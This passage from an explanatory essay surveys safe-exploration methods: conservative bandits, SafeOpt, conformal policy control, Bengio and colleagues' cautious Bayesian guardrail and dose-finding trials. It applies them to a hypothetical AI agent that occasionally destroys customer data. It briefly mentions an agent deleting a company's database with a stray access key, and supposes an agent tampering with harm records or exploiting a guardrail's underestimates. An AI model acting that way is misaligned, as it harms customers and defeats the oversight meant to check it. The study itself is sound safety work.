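| Average reward of at least $0.90 in each round | None | 25 million | 250 |
| Chance of data loss of at most 1 in 10 million in each round | None | 1 million | 10 |
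| Loss of at most $10 with probability 99% in each round | 100 million | 100 million | 1,000 |

A random draw that gives B a quarter of the tasks earns $0.90 on average, so it meets the baseline limit in every round but doesn't make any task on B safer. A limit meant to protect each customer therefore has to apply after the draw.

### Optimism about reward and pessimism about harm

The algorithms in the table's first column would need to be told which arms are safe, whereas a real algorithm has to learn this without playing an unsafe arm. Most of the research uses linear bandits, which share CLUCB's assumption that an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its features. The results of a mild action can then help the algorithm estimate the effects of a stronger one.

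Amani and colleagues' motivating example is a power company that adjusts customers' demand to cut costs but must never overload the grid. In their model, the harm is a known function of the same unknown weights that determine the cost, so the algorithm can estimate the harm without observing it. Their algorithm, Safe-LUCB, works as follows:

1. For an initial period, play random actions from a small set that would be safe under any weights in the assumed range.
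2. Estimate the weights from the results, and build a confidence set of plausible weights.
3. Keep only the actions that would meet the limit under every set of weights in the confidence set.
4. Among these, play the action with the lowest cost under the most favourable plausible weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 in each later round.

Step 3 uses a pessimistic estimate of harm, while step 4 uses an optimistic estimate of cost, just as UCB uses an optimistic estimate of reward. As the confidence set shrinks, more actions pass step 3.

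The method needs a safe starting point, which Amani and colleagues get by assuming that doing nothing is safe with room to spare and that the weights have a known maximum size. Regret also depends on the safety gap, which is the distance between the limit and the harm of the best safe action. If the gap is positive and known, the initial period grows only with the logarithm of T, and total regret grows roughly with √T. If the gap is zero, the best action lies exactly on the limit, so the algorithm can get closer to it but can never confirm that it is safe. The regret guarantee then grows with T^(2/3). For 100 million rounds, leaving out constants, T^(2/3) is about 215,000, while √T is 10,000.

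Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, start from a known baseline and require each action's average reward to stay above a threshold. Their algorithm, SEGE, explores by blending:

action = (1 − ρ) × safe action + ρ × random action.

The slack, called the exploration budget, is the difference between the baseline's average reward and the threshold. The share ρ can be at most this budget divided by the largest possible difference in average reward between two actions. SEGE plays the action that looks best only when the lower confidence bound on its reward is above the threshold.

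In their simulation, the threshold was 80% of the baseline's reward and ρ was about 22%. SEGE stayed above the threshold throughout all 250 runs. CLUCB, which protects only the running total, fell below it early on. SEGE's stricter limit made its regret grow faster at first.

*Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh, 2020) reduces the number of rounds that use the baseline from order √T to order log T. It also handles a separate harm signal with its own unknown weights. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) applies the same approach to a network of agents. *Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (2026) still blends each candidate with a known safe action, with a penalty that grows as the safe action's slack shrinks.

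Moradipari and colleagues suggest using their constraint in clinical trials. The constraint keeps the average response to each treatment close to that of the standard one, but an individual patient can still have a disastrous reaction, so they overstate its protection when they say that "this experimentation does not cause harm to any single patient's health".

### Blending A with B

The company can blend versions A and B of the agent only by sending a random share ρ of tasks to B, because there is no halfway version comparable to half a dose of a drug.

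With α = 10%, the exploration budget is 10 cents a task, and ρ depends on the worst case the company assumes for B. If the company assumes that B's average reward is at least zero, ρ can be 10%, which leads to about 100 catastrophes, as with Conservative UCB. If it allows for B destroying data on every task, ρ falls to about 1 in 500,000. B then gets about 200 tasks, and the chance of any catastrophe is 0.2%.

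SEGE would move from this small share to using B outright if B's lower confidence bound reached $0.90. With an assumed noise width of $1, a 95% bound reaches that level after about 150 tasks without a catastrophe. With B's true width of about $10,400, it would take about 16 billion tasks.

A limit on expected harm is stricter. Suppose the company records only whether a task destroys data, and sets the limit at 1 in 10 million. Before any tests, B's risk could be anything up to 100%, so B can get only one task in 10 million. Each harmless task lowers the upper bound on B's risk and raises the share of tasks B may get. Even with the exact 95% bound for a yes-or-no outcome, B would get only about 45 tasks over the whole experiment, even if it were perfectly safe. The limit protects customers very well, but the company learns almost nothing about B.

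Showing that B's risk is below 1 in 10 million takes 30 million harmless tasks with the exact bound, but more than 10 trillion with the usual sub-Gaussian bounds.

### Limiting the harm that actually occurs

An action whose average harm is well below a limit can still exceed the limit often if its results vary a lot. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) addresses this problem for cases where the action also affects how much the results vary, as when a higher dose of a drug makes a patient's response less predictable.

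In each round, the algorithm sees a list of d features X, such as a patient's test results, and chooses a dose a between 0 and 1. The outcomes are

reward = g(a) × (r(X) + reward noise),

harm = g(a) × (c(X) + harm noise).

Here g is a known curve that rises from 0 at no dose to 1 at the full dose. The functions r and c give the average reward and harm at full dose, and in the main version both are weighted sums of the features with unknown weights. The noise is sub-Gaussian, with a known width σ for harm. Because g multiplies the noise as well as the average, a larger dose makes the harm larger and more variable.

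The harm has to stay at or below τ with probability at least 1 − δ in every round. Under the sub-Gaussian tail bound, the harm noise exceeds σ√(2 ln(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. A dose is therefore safe if

g(a) × (c(X) + σ√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ τ.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so it can reject a dose that actually meets the limit.

The algorithm, High Probability Constrained UCB, does the following:

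1. In the first round, assume the highest average harm that the model allows, and give the largest dose that meets the condition.
2. In each later round, divide the past rewards and harms by g(a) to get their full-dose equivalents, and use these to estimate the two sets of weights. Leave out rounds with a dose of zero, which contain no information.
3. Build a confidence set around each estimate.
4. Put the highest plausible value of c(X) into the safety condition and find the largest dose that passes.
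5. Find the highest plausible value of r(X). If it is positive, give the largest dose that passed. If it is negative, give none.

A dose of zero causes no harm, so the algorithm has a safe fallback without needing a baseline. A second failure probability, δ′, covers the chance that the confidence sets miss the true weights.

Dragazis and Pacchiano measure regret against an algorithm that knows the true weights but has to meet the same safety condition. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret is at most about

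(1 + M/τ) × σ × d × √T,

where M is the largest possible average reward or harm at full dose, and σ is now the larger of the two noise widths. The dependence on d and T is the best possible for linear bandits. They also extend the method to more general reward and harm functions.

Although the bound does not contain δ, more safety still reduces the company's reward. A smaller δ lowers the doses available even to the ideal algorithm, and the regret does not include the reward lost this way.

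In simulations with 5 or 10 features, the harm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds. An earlier kind of algorithm, which limits only the average harm, exceeded it in 13% to 24% of rounds, depending on τ. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair because the earlier algorithm was solving an easier problem. When an action's average harm is close to the limit, noise will often push the actual harm over it.

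They also used NASA data on ageing lithium-ion batteries, with the current as the dose, the voltage change as the reward and the temperature as the harm. They fitted a linear model to about half the data and treated its weights as the truth, so this test could not show what happens when the linear model is wrong. The simulations ran for 50,000 rounds in each setting, and a failure as rare as B's would usually not occur in that many rounds.

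### What the failure probability means for B

Suppose harm is the money lost on a task and τ is $10. A rule with δ = 1% allows the loss to exceed $10 on one task in 100. B does so on one task in 100,000, a thousandth of the allowed rate. Over 100 million tasks, B would destroy about 1,000 customers' data without breaking the rule in any round.

The obvious remedy is to set δ below B's catastrophe rate, say at 1 in a million. This seems to tighten the safety condition only slightly, because δ appears only inside the square root of a logarithm. The table shows the allowance for noise, σ√(2 ln(1/δ)), and the largest value of g(a) that the condition permits for B.

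| Noise width σ | δ | Allowance for noise | Largest permitted g(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 (assumed) | 1% | $3.03 | 100% |
| $1 (assumed) | 1 in a million | $5.26 | 100% |
| $10,400 (true) | 1% | $31,600 | 0.03% |
| $10,400 (true) | 1 in a million | $54,700 | 0.02% |

With a width of $1, making δ 10,000 times smaller adds only $2.23 to the allowance. The algorithm can still use B in full, and B then breaks the rule ten times as often as δ permits. A company could set δ even lower, at 1 in 2 billion, which would keep the chance of any violation in 100 million tasks below about 5% if the promise held. But the allowance would rise only to $6.54, and the promise would still be false.

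With the true width, the condition rules out nearly all use of B, even at δ = 1%, where B meets the rule. At δ = 1 in a million, the permitted g(a) of 0.02% is about right, because it shrinks the $50,000 loss to about $9, just under the limit. But it also shrinks B's earnings to about 0.02 cents a task, so the company would do much better with A.

Scaling down the loss is different from using B less often. If the company sends 10% of its tasks to B at random, the chance of a large loss in any round is exactly 1 in a million, which meets the rule. But B still causes about 100 catastrophes, each costing the full $50,000. To use the method as intended, the company would have to reduce how much B can destroy on a single task, for example by giving it access to only a small part of the customer's data.

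Dragazis and Pacchiano note that a company that doesn't know σ can use an upper limit based on the range of the harm. For B, that is the $25,000 given earlier, which reduces the permitted use further. This approach is safe as long as the company has thought of the worst possible loss.

### Safe exploration in training from human feedback

Companies train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for responses that people prefer. Some versions maximise helpfulness subject to limits on harm. A common approach raises a penalty when the model breaks a limit and lowers it when the model complies, so the model can be unsafe for a while before the penalty is large enough to correct it.

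*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every version of the model used in training to meet the limits, including the slightly altered versions that the algorithm tests to see which changes help. People may see the responses of those versions too.

Their algorithm, ZO-LBPG, maximises

average helpfulness + η × (the sum of ln(margin) over all the limits),

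where a margin is the amount by which the model's average harmlessness exceeds a limit, and η is a small positive constant. The logarithm falls without bound as a margin approaches zero, which pushes the model away from the limit. The algorithm estimates each margin from people's judgments of whether responses are acceptable, and uses a lower confidence bound. It then keeps each update small enough to use up no more than half of any margin.

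With high probability, every version of the model during training stays within the limits. Like the linear algorithms, ZO-LBPG needs a known starting model that meets every limit with some slack. The proof also assumes that the model's average scores change smoothly with its parameters, and that near a limit some change always makes the model safer.

In a small simulated problem with three limits, about two thirds of the versions produced by a penalty-based method broke a limit, while none of ZO-LBPG's did. Chen and colleagues then trained eight parameters of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, using simulated human judgments. This time, 43.5% of the penalty-based method's versions broke the limit, and again none of ZO-LBPG's did. Helpfulness rose from 2.39 to 2.74 with ZO-LBPG and to 2.94 with the penalty-based method.

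That is a good result for a modest loss of helpfulness, but the harmlessness judgments would be expensive to collect from people. Each update used 256 judgments of each of 1,024 responses, which comes to about 79 million judgments over the 300 updates. In the theoretical bound, halving the permitted shortfall in helpfulness multiplies the number of judgments by about 256.

The guarantee applies to a model's average harmlessness, so it limits expected harm, not the harm from each response. If a task scores 1 when no data are lost and 0 when they are, B averages 0.99999 and would pass a limit of 0.999. A limit strict enough to exclude B would be very hard to check, because the error in an estimated margin shrinks with the square root of the number of responses. An accuracy of 1 in 10 million would take on the order of 100 trillion responses for each update.

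### Dose-finding trials

Cancer researchers have long used rules of this kind to choose doses in phase I trials, the first tests of a drug in people. They usually assume that a higher dose is more effective and more toxic. They try to find the maximum tolerated dose, the one whose rate of severe side effects is closest to a chosen target. *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* defines these side effects, called dose-limiting toxicities, as adverse events of grade 3 or higher on a scale where grade 5 is death.

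Aziz, Kaufmann and Riviere (2019), in *On Multi-Armed Bandit Designs for Dose-Finding Trials*, treat the 3 to 10 doses in a typical trial as arms. They give the usual target as a toxicity rate between 20% and 35%. The target is this high because the patients have life-threatening diseases, and too low a dose may do nothing for them.

The best-known procedure is the 3+3 design. Doctors give the lowest dose to three patients. If none has a severe reaction, the next three get a higher dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and doctors raise it only if none of them has a severe reaction. Otherwise the trial stops, and the doctors recommend the previous dose.

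Escalation with overdose control uses a statistical model instead. After each patient, it updates a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose. The next patient gets the dose that has a fixed probability, originally 25%, of exceeding that maximum. A 25% bound amounts to treating an overdose as three times as bad as an equally large underdose (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017, *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*). If the first patient has a severe reaction, the usual advice is to suspend or end the trial.

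Some trials raise the bound towards 50% as data come in, so that later patients get doses closer to the best estimate. Raising the bound can lead to a higher dose straight after a severe reaction. Wheeler and colleagues prevent this by raising the bound only when a patient has no such reaction. In simulated trials of 40 patients, their method identified the right dose more reliably than the original method in most of the scenarios they tried.

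Aziz and colleagues use Thompson sampling because it is not obvious how to apply UCB's optimism when the target is a particular toxicity rate rather than the highest reward. Plain Thompson sampling might jump to a dangerous dose, so one version considers only doses already tried and the next higher dose. It also excludes any dose that is too likely to be more toxic than the target dose. In simulated trials, their methods generally did better than the existing ones.

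Real trials add further precautions. *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* describes a trial of two drugs in which doctors could raise only one element of the treatment at a time and could not more than double the main drug's dose. They also could not raise either drug's dose if a patient in the current group had a severe reaction.

Simple rules remain much more common than statistical models. *Assessing the reporting quality of early phase dose-finding trial protocols* found that 42 of 58 cancer trial protocols used rules such as 3+3, and only four used a fully model-based design. The dose-finding part of these trials had a median of 30 patients.

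A few patients are enough because the harm is common. At a toxicity rate of 30%, there is a 96% chance that at least one of nine patients will have a severe reaction. It takes about 300,000 tasks to have a similar chance of seeing a catastrophe from B. If a drug killed one patient in 100,000 and was otherwise harmless, the 3+3 design would fail to move past a given dose only about once in 800 million trials.

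Researchers running dose-finding trials also get warnings that the company does not. If a dose makes a few patients ill, the next dose up will probably be worse. B's ordinary tasks all earn $1.10, so they give no sign that B can destroy a database.

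## Judging an untried action safe without trying it

A company that has never used Version B has no results from it, and B's first task could destroy a customer's data. If the company can't accept that loss, then before using B it needs a reason to think B is safe, based on evidence about something other than B.

Evidence that an untried action is safe could come from similar actions, from a safe policy that sometimes takes the same action, or from theories that predict the effects of both old and new actions. Each source relies on an assumption instead of a trial, and the company has to ask whether it could check that assumption for an AI agent.

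### Similar settings, similar effects

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, study an algorithm that chooses among many settings, such as those of a medical device, and must never choose one whose average reward is below a threshold h. They say this would be "clearly a hopeless task" without further assumptions, since the algorithm would not know where to start. They therefore assume that the designer knows at least one safe setting and that the average reward changes by at most a known amount L for each unit of distance between settings.

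If the average reward of a tried setting x is at least ℓ(x), an untried setting x′ is then safe whenever

ℓ(x) − L × distance(x, x′) ≥ h.

Suppose a setting scores at least 8, the threshold is 5, and the score changes by at most 1 per millimetre. Every setting within 3 mm is safe, including those nobody has tried. Safe linear bandits also extrapolate from tried actions to untried ones. They assume rewards are a weighted sum of features, whereas this method assumes only smoothness.

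The algorithm, SafeOpt, works as follows:

1. Start from the settings known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. This is a statistical model that gives every setting an estimated reward and a margin of uncertainty, and in which nearby settings have similar estimates.
3. Use the lower confidence bounds and the rule above to add new settings to the safe set.
4. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might allow the set to grow if they turn out well.
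5. Try whichever of these is the most uncertain, and return to step 2.

With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting SafeOpt tries has an average reward of at least h. After enough rounds, it also finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. That may not be the best setting overall, because SafeOpt cannot cross a band of unsafe settings to reach a better one.

In one test, the settings were films and the threshold was the average of all ratings. For one user, the search began with *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had given top marks. SafeOpt then suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal*, all of which the user rated above the threshold. A version of UCB without the safety rule made *So I Married an Axe Murderer* its fourth suggestion, which the user rated below the threshold.

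Sui and colleagues also used data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries, covering 126 electrode configurations. The stimulation was meant to produce strong activity in the leg muscles, and bad configurations were often painful. In 300-round tests on these data, the version of UCB soon chose configurations below the threshold. SafeOpt rarely chose such configurations, and it explored much of the region it could reach safely. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies the same algorithm to tuning the controller of a small four-rotor aircraft, starting from parameters already known to fly it safely.

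### Margins that nobody computes

The guarantee requires very wide margins. In the original theorem, the margin in round t is at least √(300γ ln³(t/δ)) standard deviations, where γ measures how much t results can reveal about the reward function. In round 100 with δ = 5%, the margin is more than 360 standard deviations even if γ is only 1.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, report that every implementation they know of uses a rule of thumb instead. This is usually a constant such as 2, and it removes the guarantee. More recent bounds are much narrower, often close to the rules of thumb, and Fiedler and colleagues built a version of SafeOpt that uses the newer bounds.

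Those bounds still require an upper limit on the function's norm, a number that reflects how large and how rough the function is. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers currently can't derive such a limit from what they usually know about a system. In their experiments, a wrong limit led to significant safety violations. They propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on L and on a limit to the measurement noise, since engineers can sometimes get L from physics or a detailed simulation. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Any such method must still assume something about the untried settings, because data from one region can't rule out a sudden drop in another.

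### The distance between two agents

Versions of an AI agent have no obvious distance between them, as electrode positions do. Suppose the company knows that A averages $1.00 and sets the threshold at $0.90. B then passes if L × distance is at most 10 cents. B's true average is 40 cents below A's, so SafeOpt would never try B with any correct value of L. But the company can't work out a correct L without knowing how bad B is.

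The obvious ways to measure distance would wrongly pass B as safe. If the company measured distance by earnings on ordinary tasks, B would be only ten cents from A. Comparing the two versions' behaviour on a sample of tasks would give much the same result, since B does something disastrous only once in 100,000 tasks. Small differences in an agent's surroundings can also have very large effects. By any ordinary measure, removing the stray access key would barely have changed the setting in which an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

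The assumption is more reasonable for a setting that limits damage. Suppose the company could cap the loss from any one task, for example by restricting how much data B can change, and B still earned $1.10 on ordinary tasks. Raising the cap by a dollar can't lower the average by more than a dollar, so L = 1 is certainly correct. The company could start with a cap of zero and let SafeOpt raise it.

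SafeOpt would raise the cap very slowly. With a threshold of $0.90, its distance rule allows increases of at most 20 cents at a time. B's average falls to $0.90 when the cap is about $20,000, so reaching that cap would take more than 100,000 increases, each requiring enough tasks to estimate the average to within a few cents. The company would at least experiment with small losses first.

Engineers of physical systems can also justify a first try by keeping it brief. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, control a system without a safe fallback or any earlier measurements. When their controller can no longer find an action that it can prove safe, it briefly tries the most promising one, measures the result and updates its model. The proof assumes a known limit on how fast the system can move, which leaves time to learn before it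 reaches the danger zone. It also assumes known smoothness limits and that some safe action always exists. In simulations, the method kept cruise control and a quadcopter safe. Other settings may not allow time to learn, since a command that deletes a database can take a customer from safety to disaster in one step.

### Overlap with a safe policy

A policy gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A company that has long used a safe policy has records of what happened after each action. If a new policy takes the same actions in different proportions, the company can estimate the new policy's harm by reweighting those records. For instance, an action that the new policy takes twice as often counts double.

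Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this idea to limit how far a new policy can depart from a safe one. The limited policy gives each action a probability proportional to

min(new policy's probability, β × safe policy's probability),

rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose an agent is clearing out old files, and β = 2:

| Action | Safe policy | New policy | Smaller of the two terms | Limited policy |
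|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the file | 90% | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Move it to the trash | 10% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Delete it permanently | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

A small β reproduces the safe policy. Raising β brings the limited policy closer to the new one, but the probability of permanent deletion stays at zero for every β because the safe policy never does it. To use the limited policy, the company can draw an action from the new policy and accept it with probability min(1, β × safe probability / new probability), drawing again if it rejects the action.

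It remains to choose β. Simply taking the most ambitious policy whose estimated harm looks acceptable would favour policies whose harm the data happen to understate. Prinster and colleagues correct for this by adding one imaginary case to the records, in which the harm is as large as possible. They then require

(sum of weight × harm over past cases) + (weight of the imaginary case × largest possible harm) ≤ τ,

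where τ is the limit on average harm. The weights sum to 1 and reflect how much likelier the limited policy is to take each action than the policies that produced the records. The search starts at a small β and stops before the first value that fails the test.

The resulting guarantee is

average harm ≤ τ + max(τ, M − τ) × ε,

where M is the largest possible harm and ε measures how much the chosen β changes, in relative terms, when one past case replaces another. The proof doesn't require a correct model of how actions cause harm. It does require that the first policy really is safe, that the two policies give positive probability to the same actions, and that the situations they face come from the same distribution.

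### Three tests with generous limits

The first of Prinster and colleagues' three main tests covers only the calibration step, with a threshold on confidence in place of β. GPT-3.5-Turbo answered about 4,850 medical questions, GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and the method removed claims with low confidence scores. The harm was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false. For limits from 0.5% to 10%, the method kept this fraction, averaged over 25 random splits of the data, at or below the limit. It also retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, and often many more.

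In the second test, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot arms, aircraft noise and medical spending. The researchers marked some unusual records as infeasible and gave them noisier measurements. The algorithm began with 48 records, set aside about ten for calibration and chose ten more. With infeasible choices limited to 20%, the method kept their rate under control while prediction error fell, in some cases lower than without the limit.

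The third test was a stand-in for protein design. A language model with 14 million parameters proposed strings of 32 symbols, some of them invalid. Without a limit on the share of invalid strings, that share soon rose above 80%. The method kept it near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% produced slightly better strings than no limit, probably because fewer proposals were wasted.

These results are useful, especially the finding that caution can improve performance. But a failure in these tests meant a false claim, a noisy measurement or a wasted proposal, and a company could tolerate far fewer lost databases.

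### A limit of one in a million

Suppose harm is 1 if a task destroys data and 0 otherwise. If all the weights are equal, the imaginary case contributes 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past cases. With ten past cases this is about 9%, below a limit of 20%. With a limit of 1 in a million, the company needs 999,999 past cases without any harm, or 1,999,999 if one of them was harmful.

The company needs more harmless cases when the weights are unequal. If the limited policy takes some action four times as often as the safe policy, as it does with the trash in the table, the imaginary case can have about four times the average weight. The company then needs about 4 million harmless cases.

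An established product may well have them. If A has completed 100 million tasks, the company can calibrate on A's record without exposing anyone to B. The company would need a record of each task's outcome and a way to compute how likely each version was to take the action that A took.

The last term of the guarantee is a bigger problem. With τ = 20%, an ε of 1% raises the bound on average harm only to 20.8%. With τ = 1 in a million, the same ε raises it to about 1%, or 10,000 times the intended limit. The bound stays close to the limit only if replacing one past case changes β by no more than about one part in a million on average. A single recorded catastrophe could change β by much more.

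### Which actions the two versions share

If an "action" is the choice of which version gets a task, the method can never try B. The safe policy always chooses A, so B's probability under it is zero, and so is any multiple of that probability.

It makes more sense to treat the agent's commands as the actions. The limit then gives some protection even without calibration. In the table, the limited policy takes each action at most four times as often as the safe policy. If harm depends only on the situation and the action, the limited policy can cause at most four times the safe policy's harm. Version A never destroys data, so a policy that takes only actions A might have taken in the same situation will not destroy data either.

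The company gives up whatever B earns from commands that A never uses, even if those commands are safe. The limited version of B can still keep much of the extra ten cents if it comes from choosing better among A's usual commands.

Long tasks make the overlap much smaller. If B is twice as likely as A to choose each command in a sequence of 20, it is about a million times as likely to produce the whole sequence. To treat the sequence as a single action, the company would have to either suppress it almost entirely or calibrate on about a trillion tasks. The company would also need the full plan in advance, since it can't reject a sequence the agent has already run on a live database.

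Limiting each command separately keeps the ratios small. But an agent's early commands affect the situations it faces later, so B may reach situations that A never faced, which violates the assumption that both policies face the same ones. A command that was harmless whenever A used it, such as emptying a temporary folder, may be disastrous if B has just moved the customer's records there.

Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only average harm, as Prinster and colleagues acknowledge, so one customer with an unusual system could bear most of the risk.

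### The most cautious plausible theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) want to block dangerous actions without having to learn from the harm they cause. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of the world, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could miss a danger that only the correct member sees. If the committee instead uses its members' highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the true risk.

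Some theories are more plausible than others, so each has a prior weight, which the data turn into a posterior weight. The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, but Bengio and colleagues show that the chance of its posterior weight ever falling below δ times its prior weight is at most δ. The same reasoning shows that a gambler in a fair game has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20.

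This leads to the following safety check, or guardrail:

1. Rank the theories by posterior weight.
2. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a chosen fraction, the cutoff, of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it.
3. Find the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory gives for the proposed action.
4. Block the action if this probability exceeds the limit.

If the cutoff is below δ times the true theory's prior weight, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays on the list in every round. As long as it stays on the list, the figure in step 3 is never lower than the true probability of harm, even in the first round and for actions that nobody has tried.

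A simpler version of the bound doesn't need the list:

true probability of harm ≤ (the largest value of posterior weight × predicted harm for any theory) / (δ × the true theory's prior weight).

This bound can be very loose. If the true theory starts with a weight of one in a million and δ is 5%, the formula multiplies the largest product by 20 million. A theory with a weight of 1% that predicts harm once in 1,000 tries then raises the bound to 200, even though a probability can't be more than 1.

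Bengio and colleagues also prove a tighter result for independent data from a fixed distribution. With enough data, the theory with the largest product of weight and predicted harm gives a valid bound by itself. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns, because that agent's data aren't independent draws from a fixed distribution.

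### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a bandit with ten arms that explodes if a reward is too high. They chose this rule to imitate cases where profit conflicts with safety. The agent can see each arm's ten yes-or-no features. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list, and the actual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with 1,024 equally weighted theories, one for each possible list. It learns about other arms from each reward because the arms share features.

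The bandit explodes when a reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical game. Playing an arm whose average equals the threshold causes an explosion half the time. A game ends after 25 rounds, after an explosion, or when the guardrail has blocked every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 games at each of several limits on the probability of an explosion.

They compared their guardrails with one that used the average prediction of all the theories, weighted by plausibility, and with one that used the true theory, which would not be known in practice. The guardrail using the true theory almost eliminated explosions when the risk limit was low. At a limit of 10% per round, explosions were common even with the exact risks, since a 10% risk in each of 25 rounds gives about a 93% chance of an explosion.

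The averaging guardrail also prevented explosions at low limits, but it allowed many at higher ones and generally earned less reward than the cheating guardrail. The cautious guardrail's results depended heavily on its cutoff. With a cutoff close to 1, it considered only the leading theories and rarely blocked anything, so explosions were frequent. With a cutoff close to zero, it blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions but little reward. At cutoffs in between, it performed about as well as simple averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

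The theorem gives a 95% guarantee only at cautious cutoffs, below about 1 in 20,000, because each theory has a prior weight of 1/1,024. In a separate test, higher cutoffs usually led the guardrail to underestimate the risk of arms that exploded half the time.

The experiment shows that the trade-off is severe even in a small problem where the agent can examine every theory and one of them is exactly right. A company using an AI agent would have neither advantage, and catastrophes would be far rarer.

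### Applying the guardrail to Version B

Suppose the company gives a prior weight of 99% to the theory that B never destroys data and 1% to the theory that B destroys data once in 100,000 tasks. The company wants to block any action with a risk above 1 in 10 million.

The average prediction is 1% of 1 in 100,000, or 1 in 10 million. That equals the limit, so a guardrail based on the average would allow B. The cautious guardrail would block it. With δ = 5%, its cutoff must be below 5% of 1%, or 0.05%. The dangerous theory's 1% probability is well above that, and the theory puts the risk at 100 times the limit.

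The cautious guardrail correctly blocks B, but it would also block a safe version that looked the same. The dangerous theory stays on the list until B has completed about 300,000 harmless tasks, and the guardrail prevents B from doing any. If B destroys data once in 100,000 tasks, it has about a 5% chance of completing 300,000 without a catastrophe, which is the failure probability the company accepted.

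The company also has to choose the cutoff without knowing the true theory's prior weight. If it had given the dangerous theory a weight of one in a million but kept the same cutoff, the guardrail would have excluded that theory and allowed B.

### Which theories to include

The guarantee fails if the company leaves out the true theory. Suppose it considers only two theories, that B is perfect and that B sometimes makes minor mistakes. The guardrail then calculates zero risk of catastrophe and approves B. If B destroys a database, Bayes' rule requires dividing by zero, because that event had zero probability under every theory, and the weights on the theories are no longer defined.

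The company could avoid this by listing possible catastrophe rates without explaining them. It might give equal weight to eight theories, in which B destroys data never, once in 10 tasks, once in 100, and so on down to once in 10 million. B's true rate is on this list, and the company doesn't need to foresee that an agent might find an access key in an unrelated file. But the list also includes a rate of once in 10 tasks, so the guardrail blocks B immediately, as it would any new version. With δ = 5%, B would have to complete about 4.6 million harmless tasks before the highest plausible risk fell to 1 in 10 million.

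Data can't rule out some theories that predict harm. For example, the theory that A will work perfectly until next January and then delete everything fits A's entire record. If that theory's prior weight is high enough, the guardrail will block A in January even if A is safe. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

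They also leave open how to do the calculation for a realistic set of theories, which would be far too large to check one by one. They suggest training a neural network to estimate the weights and search for cautious theories. The network's mistakes could be dangerous, because an agent that learns which actions are allowed might find the ones whose risk the network underestimates.

An agent might also tamper with the record of harm. The theory that an action causes harm and the theory that it causes *recorded* harm make the same predictions until someone tampers with the record, so earlier data cannot distinguish them. With a low enough cutoff, the guardrail keeps both theories on its list, so it can block the first attempt at tampering if tampering is harmful under the true theory. After a successful attempt, the data would favour the wrong theory.

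To approve a safe new version without first running it on customers, the guardrail needs theories that connect the new version to evidence the company already has. A list of catastrophe rates doesn't do this, because A's record isn't evidence about B's rate. A more specific theory might be that B can't delete the database because its credentials don't permit deletion. That theory would justify giving B a first task, and the company could test it by using those credentials to try to delete a disposable copy of the database.

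## Losses that cannot be recovered: ruin, abstaining and asking for help

A regret guarantee covers a sum over many rounds, so any single loss matters less the longer the experiment runs. Researchers usually ask for regret that grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round approaches zero. If Version B destroys one customer's data during 100 million tasks, the $50,000 loss averages a twentieth of a cent per task. An algorithm could cause ten or a hundred such losses and still meet the requirement as T grows.

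That is reasonable if later gains can make up for earlier mistakes. If they can't, the loss is irreparable. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, give the example of a self-driving car, which can't make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards. They observe that nearly all the theory of sequential decisions assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that every mistake is recoverable. In a bandit problem, assuming that every arm's average reward is bounded is enough to ensure this. The expected loss from trying any arm once is then limited, so an algorithm can try every arm and still recover.

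Some definitions of regret make the assumption harder to see. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that some researchers judge an agent only by how well it does from its current state. Once an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, all its actions may be equally useless, so by this standard it makes no further mistakes.

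### The survival bandit

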